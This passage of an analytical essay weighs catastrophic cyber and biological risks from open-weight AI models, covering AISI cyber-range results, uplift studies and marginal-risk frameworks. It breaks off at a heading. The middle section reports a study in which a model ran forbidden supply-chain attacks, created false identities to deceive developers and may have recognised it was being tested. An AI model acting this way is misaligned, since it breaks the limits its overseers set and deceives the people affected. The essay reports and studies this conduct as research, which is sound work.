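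NotPetya was a program that spread by itself and made computers unusable. It entered Ukraine through an update to a widely used accounting program and then reached companies around the world. American and British officials blamed the Russian military. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. According to Wired, Maersk could do so partly because one copy of a vital directory survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it from the network. The drug company Merck lost production and had to borrow doses of a vaccine from an American government stockpile.

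Attackers encrypted office computers at Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel, partly because of panic buying.

The American record is similar. The blogger nathanhammer reviews official reports in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* and finds that no cyberattack has blacked out the American grid, taken control of a gas pipeline or sent contaminated water to a tap. In January 2024, attackers made a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for 30 to 45 minutes. The same reports describe Chinese state hackers who had been inside American infrastructure networks for at least five years, preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. The lack of a disaster may therefore partly reflect restraint by states that could have done more.

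### What would make the damage last?

Software can destroy machinery as well as files. In 2007 American government engineers wrecked a diesel generator in a test by sending it harmful commands. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Backups cannot restore a broken machine, so the time to recover depends on how soon somebody can repair or replace it.

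Large power transformers are the usual example. They change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and cities. Many weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build them to order. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the American president, reported in June 2024 that large transformers took 80 to 210 weeks (about eighteen months to four years) to arrive.

Those waiting times are for an ordinary market, and a large attack would lengthen them. Suppose an attack destroyed 60 transformers in a country with no spares, and manufacturers could supply 15 extra ones a year. The last replacement would arrive after four years, even if deliveries began at once.

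Losing transformers does not always cut off the power. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 of them at a substation in California. Operators rerouted electricity and avoided a major blackout, and repairs took about four weeks. No publicly known cyberattack has destroyed a large transformer, so the claim that an attack could cause a blackout lasting years is based on engineering arguments and replacement times.

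Damage can also last longer if many systems fail together because they share a component. If 100 electricity companies each had an independent 1% chance of a serious outage every year, they would suffer one a year on average, and the other 99 could usually send crews and equipment. If all 100 instead relied on one program with a 1% yearly chance of failing, the average would still be one outage a year, but all 100 companies would have their outages at the same time, about once a century. A few decades of records might show no sign of the danger, and when the program failed, no unaffected company would be left to help.

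In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, but most of the machines were working again within ten days. Faster patching may make such accidents more common. Adevărul reports that American officials have linked hurried updates to several recent outages, including one that affected air traffic.

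### How a blackout kills

An outage becomes deadly when it lasts longer than people's reserves of heat, water, fuel or medicine. In February 2021 a winter storm in Texas cut off power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, some for days. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, about two-thirds from exposure to cold. That count includes road accidents and other deaths that working power might not have prevented. Researchers who compared total deaths with those in a normal winter estimated a higher toll.

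The Texas grid's operator said the grid had been less than five minutes from a complete collapse, which could have left the state without power for weeks. Staff prevented the collapse by deliberately cutting off power to customers. In a longer blackout, most deaths might come later, as generators ran out of diesel, pumps stopped and patients missed treatment.

Puerto Rico gives some idea of the scale. After Hurricane Maria struck in September 2017, it took about 11 months to restore everyone's electricity. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in roughly the first five months, or about one for every 1,100 residents. At that rate, about 300,000 people would die in a country of 340 million.

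That comparison could be wrong in either direction. The hurricane killed some people directly and destroyed roads and houses, which a cyberattack would not do. But Puerto Rico received food, fuel and engineers from the American mainland, and a country that had lost its whole grid might have to wait much longer for help.

### What AI systems can do in simulated attacks

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice, to test how well AI can attack whole networks. One range represents a company's network and requires 32 steps from the first search to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 14 to 20 hours to complete it.

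*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares models given the same computing budget on this range. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Increasing the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, to which Anthropic had restricted access, became the first model to finish all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished in six of ten attempts.

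Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. The 95% intervals for the two success rates overlap widely, running from about 7% to 65% and from 26% to 88%. A small improvement at each step could also have doubled the success rate. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a 30% chance of finishing would require a 96.3% chance of success at each step, and a 60% chance would require 98.4%.

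Industrial systems were harder at first. By February, the best models had averaged fewer than two steps on a seven-step range that imitates an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial part. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

AISI then built a more secure company network, without deliberately leaving a way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to take it over. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of the network in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful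 run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

### What the simulations leave out

The 32-step range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the models. The December range had automatic protection on its computers, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits, including older security updates and a small network without real users. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

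Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The test had no defenders, so it was too easy compared with attacking a well-staffed company, but perhaps not compared with attacking a small water company with no security team.

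The company ranges also contain no industrial equipment, and an attacker who has taken over an office network still has more to do before breaking a pump or a transformer. Even the industrial range cannot show how long engineers would need to repair real machinery. All these tests end when the attacker reaches a technical goal, so they measure the chance of a successful intrusion but not the recovery, which determines whether the harm is reversible.

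Real attacks have so far achieved less than simulated ones. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that in January 2026 attackers used Claude against a Mexican water utility and found its monitoring screens but failed to reach the operational controls. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that an AI-powered attack later that year took some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days. Both attacks resemble earlier recoverable incidents.

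### Attacks through shared software

A supply-chain attack, such as NotPetya, harms many organisations by tampering with software they all use. After AI models attacked real open-source projects during evaluations, AISI researchers studied whether newer models would do this without being asked. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models difficult security challenges in which other people's software was off limits.

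Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model attempted such an attack from start to finish. GPT-5.5 never did, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 29.2% of the time. GPT-6 Astra created false identities to deceive software developers and sometimes made harmless contributions before malicious ones. When the researchers ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked less often but did not stop.

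The experiment measured what the model tried to do. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so the rates do not show how often real developers would have accepted the malicious code. Souly and colleagues also suspect that GPT-6 Astra sometimes behaved as it did because it recognised the simulation. Still, the finding is directly relevant to shared components because the model repeatedly chose a kind of attack that can reach many victims at once.

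AISI tested only closed models, with their cyber safeguards switched off. The results therefore suggest what a user could do with an equally capable open model. Open models trail closed ones by months, and the gap may be wider in this field. Frenos, a security company, asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. Yeni Şafak reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans about 90% of the time, compared with 36% for the best open-weight model. Frenos sells protection against such attacks. It did not name the models or test whether they could carry out the plans.

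### Does the argument carry over from biology?

The argument about irreversible harm is weaker for infrastructure than for pathogens. A power cut does not spread from person to person. The repair crews, engineering drawings and tools already exist when the attack begins, whereas a vaccine maker may have to wait for an unfamiliar pathogen to appear before designing the remedy. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, expected AI cyberattacks to be big and hard to stop but "likely recoverable if we prepare".

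Ukraine's experience is stronger evidence on this question than forecasts are. Since October 2022 Russia has repeatedly struck the country's power stations and substations with missiles and drones, doing far more physical damage than the earlier hacks. Ukrainians have suffered long blackouts and some have died, but the state has kept working. Its engineers have repaired equipment between attacks, and other countries have sent transformers and electricity. A country that could not get such help, perhaps because its neighbours were under attack too, might do worse.

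One successful attack on infrastructure is also rarely enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a country has ten separate regional grids, and any region that keeps its power can rescue the others. The attacker then has to disable all ten, although it is usually the defender who has to succeed everywhere. If the attacker has an independent 50% chance of disabling each grid, the chance of disabling all ten is about 0.1%.

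Simultaneous attacks could remove much of that protection. If AI raised the chance of disabling each grid from 50% to 90%, the chance of disabling all ten would rise to 35%. If all the grids depended on one vulnerable program, a single successful attack might disable them all. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents make many parallel attacks affordable, including attacks on unusual systems that once required too much manual work. This matters for infrastructure, which has been protected partly by the variety of its equipment. At $168 each, a thousand runs like those in AISI's December test would cost $168,000, not counting the work of getting into a thousand real networks.

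A coordinated attack also has more chances to fail. If attackers must hide in 100 networks until an agreed date, and defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing each intrusion, the chance that all 100 stay hidden is 0.6%. One discovery could alert the other operators. But the Chinese hackers who stayed in American networks for years show that the chance of detection can be low. A warning also helps only if other operators can find and remove the intruders before the attack.

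The evidence supports average parity for most cyberattacks, including many that interrupt essential services. The argument from biology applies fully only when outside help is unavailable and an attack destroys equipment across a large area or disables it for longer than reserves last. Such an attack might kill hundreds of thousands of people even if engineers eventually rebuilt everything. Past extortion and brief outages are weak evidence of how likely such an attack is, because they rarely test physical repair and almost never test it everywhere at once. No recorded incident has come close to the worldwide failure that a permanent collapse would require.

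Publishing the weights of a model that could carry out such an attack would still be irrevocable. After a first disaster, engineers could at least close the routes the attackers had used, which is often easier than protecting billions of people from a new disease. But industrial controllers can stay in service for decades, and some cannot be updated. Replacing them might take years, and meanwhile anyone who had kept a copy of the model could try the same routes elsewhere.

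## Is a catastrophic attack too unlikely to weigh against open release?

As far as anyone knows, nobody has started a pandemic on purpose, and no hacker has blacked out a whole country for months. Sceptics think there are good reasons for this and doubt that better AI models will remove them. They add that developers should not give up the everyday benefits of open models to prevent an attack that may never happen.

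### Few people want mass death, and fewer could cause it

David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people "don't want to do terrorism". Biological terrorism is rarer than terrorism in general, and the best-known cases killed few people or none.

| Case | Attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 1984 | Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who contaminated restaurant food | 751 people ill, no deaths |
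| Japan, 1990 to 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | Several biological attacks, no known deaths |
| United States, 2001 | Bruce Ivins, a government anthrax researcher, according to the FBI | Five deaths and 17 other people ill, from letters containing anthrax |

Aum Shinrikyo had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists. Its biological attacks still failed, in one case because members spread a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. The cult's sarin attack on the Tokyo underground killed people, but sarin is a chemical and cannot spread from person to person. Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, was one of the leading US experts on anthrax weapons. A gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as the letters killed.

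Many more people have the skill to carry out a biological attack but no motive. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history.

In a 2010 essay, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that terrorists leave many easy plots unused because attacks are harder to carry out than people imagine and few people want to try. If those few rarely attempt simple attacks, they are unlikely to be waiting for help with a very difficult one. Most of them also prefer proven methods. According to Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026), guns, homemade bombs and vehicles accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Experimenting with new weapons takes time and money, and gives intelligence services more chances to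 notice. The Cipher Brief's *25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse* (2026) likewise argues that chemical and biological attacks are so complex that security services should become aware of the planning.

A catastrophic attack has required both motive and skill in the same person or group, and each is rare. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass death, one in 10,000 has the skill, and neither trait affects the other. Among eight billion people, 8,000 have the motive, but on average fewer than one has both. If AI raised the share with the skill to one in 100, about 80 people would have both. Amodei made this argument in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he worried that a powerful model could give intelligence to malicious people of only average ability.

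If American universities have awarded 10,000 biology doctorates a year since 2001, about 250,000 graduates have lived a combined total of about three million years since finishing. No public record shows any of them carrying out a deadly biological attack, so by the rule of three, the rate is probably below about one attack per million people per year. That is reassuring for a group of 250,000, but if 100 million people had the same skills and motives, the bound would still allow 100 attacks a year. At a thousandth of that rate, there would be one attack every ten years.

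These figures are not forecasts, because no model yet gives its user the equivalent of a doctorate. People who spend years in training may also be less violent than the general population, or more closely watched. Still, the calculation shows that the rarity of attacks by today's experts is weak evidence that attacks would stay rare if far more people had the same expertise.

The number of attackers who would use the new ability is harder to estimate. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) argues that terrorists favour cheap and reliable tools and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (Byman and Subrahmanian) predicts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Cambridge research on Boko Haram fits that prediction. *Terrorists Aren't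 Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), which draws on interviews with 27 former members, reports that the group has used leading AI models since 2023 to make bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and operate captured weapons. None of the cases came close to a mass-casualty catastrophe.

Boko Haram's experience suggests that terrorists will use AI, but mostly to improve familiar weapons. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) concludes that AI companies should take conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. That is sensible advice about the most likely attacks, but it doesn't settle how much to worry about a contagious weapon, which could do more harm in one use than decades of bombings.

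### Is hands-on knowledge the real barrier?

Whether AI can give motivated attackers the skill they lack depends on what that skill consists of. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, argued in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that outsiders overestimate the importance of recipes and equipment. She studied the Soviet and American bioweapons programmes and smaller ones, including Aum Shinrikyo's. Soviet scientists needed several years to reproduce an existing anthrax weapon at a new factory in Kazakhstan, even though they had written instructions and colleagues who had made it before.

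The instructions left out what scholars call tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily put into words. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. A cook who can tell by touch when dough is ready has this kind of knowledge. Ouagrham-Gormley also emphasised management. Scientists solve problems by talking to one another, and a secret programme that keeps its staff apart loses much of that help. A terrorist cell hiding from the police has the same difficulty, usually with less money and fewer experts.

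The main reply comes from Brent and McKelvey's RAND paper, which argued that models could already guide motivated users. As *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains, they break tacit knowledge into separate abilities, such as choosing between methods or working out why a step failed, and argue that a model could explain many of these in words. If so, much of the knowledge was tacit only because nobody had written it down for a beginner.

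Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who killed 77 people in 2011. He had no scientific training, but he built a large bomb using information from the internet and recorded how he dealt with problems. They claim that his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

Breivik's attack is weaker evidence than it seems. His bomb killed eight people and his shooting attack killed 69, which supports the sceptics' view that simple weapons cause most deaths. His success in building a working bomb was also unusual. Faisal Shahzad trained with militants in Pakistan, but the bomb he left in Times Square in 2010 failed. Studying only attackers who succeeded doesn't reveal how often others fail. Skill with explosives also may not transfer to working with living organisms.

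Later evidence partly supports each side. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a 2025 test that SecureBio designed to measure hands-on knowledge. Jasper Götting, who worked on the test, told Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit because they cannot hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience. A model can hold that many facts, but the test was written and required no lab work.

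The trial by Hong and colleagues and its later reanalysis suggest that instructions can teach a beginner part of what they lack, but that the rest has to come from practice. The need for tacit knowledge therefore delays attackers more than it stops them. Someone who can spend a year failing in private can acquire a good deal of it, and a patient adviser should shorten the process. AI could also make organisation less of a barrier, since one person with a capable model has fewer colleagues to recruit, trust and hide. That person would still need to obtain materials and avoid detection. Planning where and how to release an agent requires no laboratory skill, but Manheim points out that Aum's members never worked out how to do this effectively with their sarin, and that their original plan could have killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

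### Did the early studies show any added danger?

Much of the early case for restricting open models rested on thin research. In November 2023 the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science?*, which checked the sources behind the biological claims in a policy paper on powerful open models. Apart from statements by Anthropic, whose data outsiders could not see, most of the citations led back to a single classroom exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned chatbots about pandemic pathogens for an hour.

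1a3orn's main objection was that the exercise had no control group. Nobody had asked similar students to find the same information with a search engine, so the result could not show what the chatbots added. The 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues has a similar gap. Its participants used two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with safeguards and one without. The comparison shows what removing safeguards does to a model's answers but not whether the model is more useful than the internet.

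A 2024 study by the RAND researchers Mouton, Lucas and Guest did include a control group. They asked teams to plan a biological attack, and teams with a chatbot and the internet did not produce significantly better plans than teams with the internet alone. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues reviewed the field in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They found that the studies were early, often speculative and limited in method, and concluded that the language models and biological design tools then available posed no immediate risk. They called for more rigorous tests and did not claim that future models would be safe.

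Newer tests address part of 1a3orn's objection. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small controlled trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 63% for those who also had Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was testing its own model, and the trial measured the quality of written plans. Writing about a later model, Anthropic said it was "not sure" how uplift in an evaluation translates into uplift in the real world.

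Independent tests have also found that models help too readily with dangerous requests. Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit, asked 27 models about weapons of mass destruction and reported in July 2026 that 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available. It judged that a third gave real help with making such a weapon or planning an attack.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) accepts that recent research points to a greater biological danger than earlier studies found, and warns that its own estimates may be too low. It also notes that the studies used different methods and measured different outcomes. These differences matter because a model can greatly improve a written plan without improving anyone's laboratory work.

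The sceptics were right about the evidence of 2023, and they are still right to demand a control group. But the 2023 studies could not have shown that models were safe either, and the models they tested are now obsolete. Researchers have since shown that newer models help people write plans and can solve laboratory problems on paper, but not that any model raises the success rate of a complete laboratory project, let alone an attack.

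### Can a tiny chance of disaster justify anything?

Some critics object to the form of the argument, regardless of the laboratory evidence. If a harm is large enough, multiplying it by even a minute probability gives a large number, which could justify almost any restriction. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, a name that Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to reward you enormously. You think he is lying, but he can always name a bigger reward, and at some point the tiny chance that he is honest seems to outweigh the money. Handing over the wallet would still be a mistake, so a decision rule that requires it must be flawed.

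This objection can apply to one risk and not to another with the same expected loss. On Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10,000 lives. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people means the same expected loss each year. Over 50 years, the attack has about a 5% chance of happening, while the extinction event would have a chance of about one in 20 billion, even if the risk recurred every year.

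People routinely spend money to guard against disasters that have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given year. For decades, the Dutch government required the sea defences of its most populated coast to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years. Few people would call this a case of Pascal's mugging, because engineers could explain how the flood would happen and what the dikes would cost.

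The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the astronomical figures themselves. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he shows that a high risk of extinction makes preventing extinction less valuable than it seems, because a species in constant danger has a short future to protect. If each century carries a 20% chance of extinction, humanity can expect four more centuries. Removing all the risk from the present century raises that to five. With a population of eight billion, the extra century amounts to roughly ten billion lives, a million times fewer than Bostrom's estimate.

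Bostrom's larger number applies again if the danger is temporary and later centuries are safe, as some of his allies believe. Either way, Thorstad's calculation barely affects the case for preventing an attack that kills 10 million people now. Thorstad has separately argued that published estimates of existential risk from biology rest on little evidence. One can accept that and still think a smaller pandemic is likely enough to prepare for.

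A better objection is that nobody knows whether the chance is one in a thousand. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Analysts usually get probabilities from a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and they have neither for AI extinction. They must rely on personal judgement, which is hard to check for rare events. Forecasting tournaments often score people by the square of their error. A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is 0.01% loses, on average, only about 0.0001 points on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone could exaggerate such a risk a hundredfold and still have a good overall record.

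*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written for Breakthrough Journal by longtime critics of environmental doom predictions, makes a related complaint about seemingly precise estimates of catastrophe. It favours examining how each disaster could happen, and it accepts that criminals and other non-state actors could use AI to do terrible damage. This approach seems workable for biological attacks, since researchers can test many of the steps and some historical cases exist. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is therefore weaker against an estimate of bioterrorism than against an estimate of extinction.

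Even so, estimates of the risk are unreliable. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with forecasters who had good records on geopolitical questions. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of leading virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but o3 had already reached it when researchers ran the test. The timing was the part of the forecast that could be checked, and the experts' large error on it is a reason to distrust their other estimates.

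Even if we distrust expert estimates of the risk, we don't know whether they are too high or too low. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that risk analysis can miss disasters nobody has thought of, because people tend to infer future risks only from past experience. They propose that analysts write and refine detailed scenarios before assigning probabilities. This could correct estimates that are too low, but vivid stories can also make unlikely events seem probable.

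If the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people is between one in 100,000 and one in 100, expected deaths range from 100 to 100,000 a year. At the low end, a government might still pay for cheap precautions, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, but would struggle to justify restricting useful models. At the high end, strict limits could be reasonable if they removed much of the danger. A range that wide cannot support a confident decision either to restrict or to release. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that a government has to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, which favours measures that make sense across the whole range.

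### What would change each side's mind?

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, which ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Stephen Casper also co-authored, with Peppin, the review that found no immediate biological risk in 2024.

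In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects it to involve cyber, biological or chemical methods, and predicts that the attackers will probably use an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. He sees credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already, but is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less open research.

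If the first major attack instead came through a well-protected closed model, that would count against his view of where the danger lies. But the prediction would be hardest to confirm if the attack came through an open model, as predicted, because nobody keeps a central log of how people use open models.

A confirmed prediction would not prove the case about irreversible catastrophes either. Ten million deaths is 200,000 times as many as fifty, and a computer attack could pass the $1 billion threshold without killing anyone. NotPetya did about ten times that damage in 2017. A similar attack using AI would show that somebody had the motive and a capable model, but it would be weak evidence about pandemics. A biological attack that failed at a late stage could be more informative, especially if the attacker's notes showed that a model had solved a problem that had stopped earlier groups.

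A long period without a major attack would only partly support the sceptics. Casper expected an open model to match the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around the end of 2026. If the yearly chance of a major attack, as he defines it, were 50% after such a release, there would be only a 3% chance of five years without one. Five quiet years would therefore be strong evidence that the risk was lower, but they would provide almost no evidence about a catastrophe with a yearly chance of one in a thousand.

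Better trials could settle more of the dispute sooner. If people with some scientific training completed far more of a harmless but realistic laboratory project with a 2026 open model than with the internet alone, many sceptics would have to reconsider. If a large trial lasting many months found no such difference, people who fear open release would have to explain why an attacker should expect to do better.

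## How do assessments of added risk treat unlikely catastrophes?

1a3orn's complaint that the early biology studies had no control group was in effect a demand for evidence of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. A model that repeats what anyone can find in a library adds little, however alarming its answers sound. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of an open model, adapted from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how.

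### Six steps applied to a pandemic

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to automated searches for software flaws and to faked sexual images of real people. The table applies the same steps to a biological threat.

| Step | What the analyst has to state | Example: a small group tries to start a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who might attack, with what resources and by what method | A few people with some scientific training, little money and a year to spend |
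| 2. Existing risk | How dangerous the threat is without open models | Few biological attacks on record, and no known deliberate pandemic |
| 3. Existing defences | What already prevents or limits such attacks | Checks on orders for synthetic DNA, police work, disease surveillance, vaccines that take most of a year |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add, given those defences | Large gains on written tests, no clear gain in the one large laboratory trial |
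| 5. Ease of defence | How far new defences could offset the addition | Slow progress, because trials and factories take time |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What the answer depends on | Whether novices in a trial resemble attackers, and whether newer models help more |

None of the steps requires the analyst to state how many people an attack could kill or whether the damage could be repaired, though the analyst can include both. For example, an analyst who writes "no deliberate pandemic on record" under existing risk describes only the past. With the same record, the analyst could instead write "a 0.1% yearly chance of 10 million deaths", which includes the size of the possible loss.

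Irreparable harm matters most in the two steps about defence. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to anticipate how defences will adapt to a new risk, but defences that adapt only after a pandemic come too late for the people it killed. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggest that a firm limit on AI capability may need to come earlier for biological and similar weapons than for cyberattacks, because defences against those weapons are often slower and more expensive to build.

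The analyst should consider in the last step that the release can't be undone. A developer can't withdraw an open model if an assumption about it turns out to be wrong, so the analyst has more reason to check the assumption before release.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot by itself determine whether a model should be released openly. It has no method for weighing added risk against the benefits of openness, and it covers only known kinds of threat.

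### Does insufficient evidence mean low risk?

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. The 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues on pandemic pathogens described the threat and at least partly covered existing defences, but left out the other four steps. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the incomplete studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk, though they did not call those studies wrong.

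Read literally, that verdict leaves the risk unknown. Their cyber example comes closer to treating missing evidence as reassurance. They judged the marginal risk to be low partly because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for software flaws with open models. They also noted that attackers already had automated tools and that defenders had better access to their own systems. They stated their assumption that the offense-defense balance would not change dramatically as models improved, so a reader can tell when the judgement needs redoing. AISI's 2026 tests, in which models took over whole simulated networks, are a good reason to redo it.

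They reached the opposite conclusion about faked sexual images. Open models had made such images much easier to produce, several real incidents had already harmed people, and defence looked difficult, so they judged the marginal risk considerable. The method works well for a harm this common because victims and journalists supply evidence quickly. For a rare catastrophe, the fourth step may contain almost no evidence until the attack happens. A developer that publishes whenever this evidence is missing is treating unknown risk as low risk, even if its report describes the risk differently.

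One way to avoid this is to count uncertainty against release. Raman and colleagues explain that an assessor can compare a limit with either the average estimate of the benefit to attackers or the upper end of its confidence interval. Suppose the limit is a doubling of novices' success in the laboratory. In the 2025 trial, novices with AI completed the core sequence 0.79 times as often as those without it. That estimate is well below the limit, but the upper end of the interval was 2.62, which is above it. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger study when the interval overlaps the limit. For an open model, the developer has to run that study before release.

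### Added to what?

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack would be 0.05% without modern AI, is 0.10% with the models already available, and would be 0.11% after a new release. The release would make the risk more than twice what it would be without AI, and a tenth higher than it is today. Both comparisons are accurate, but a developer that wants to publish will prefer the comparison with today's risk.

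Alaga and Chen (2025) call these the "pre-AI" and "post-AI" baselines. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, they reviewed AI companies' safety policies and found the companies inconsistent about which baseline they meant. They worry that with post-AI baselines, every model can look safe on its own while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers name the baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes too high.

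*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, also lists human performance on the same task and the company's own previous model as possible baselines. Some companies now use their competitors' models as the baseline, and their policies let them weaken safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies such a provision at Google DeepMind. It also scores companies on whether they define acceptable risk in terms that outsiders can verify, and every company scored below 25%.

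Raman and colleagues point out a further problem with assessing open models against a baseline that includes closed ones. If an open model only matches a closed one, an assessor may record no added risk, even though the release has made permanent a capability that could previously be revoked.

### Ten small increases

Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people starts at 0.10%, and each of ten open releases raises it by a tenth of its previous level. After the tenth release, the chance is 0.10% × 1.1^10, or about 0.26%.

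| After release | Yearly risk | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.26% | 10% | 159% |

Expected deaths rise from 10,000 to about 26,000 a year over ten releases. If an assessor allows any release that adds less than 15% to the latest level, all ten pass. If the assessor instead allows no more than a 50% rise over the starting level, the fifth release fails.

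Increases this small would also be very hard to measure. In the 2025 trial, 6.6% of novices without AI completed the core sequence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of a tenth, to about 7.3%, researchers would need roughly 23,000 people in each group, about 300 times as many as the trial had. If ten such increases compounded, the risk would more than double, yet a study of each one could find "no significant increase".

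Raman and colleagues call it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release only by comparing it with earlier ones. They argue that with more models coming out every year, using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk.

The example assumes that nothing reduces the risk between releases. If better defences cut it by 10% each time, it would be about 0.09% after ten releases, slightly below where it started. A release might also add no risk. The calculation shows that a series of releases can be dangerous even if each one looks acceptable, but nobody has determined whether actual releases have had this effect.

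### Why assess one release at a time?

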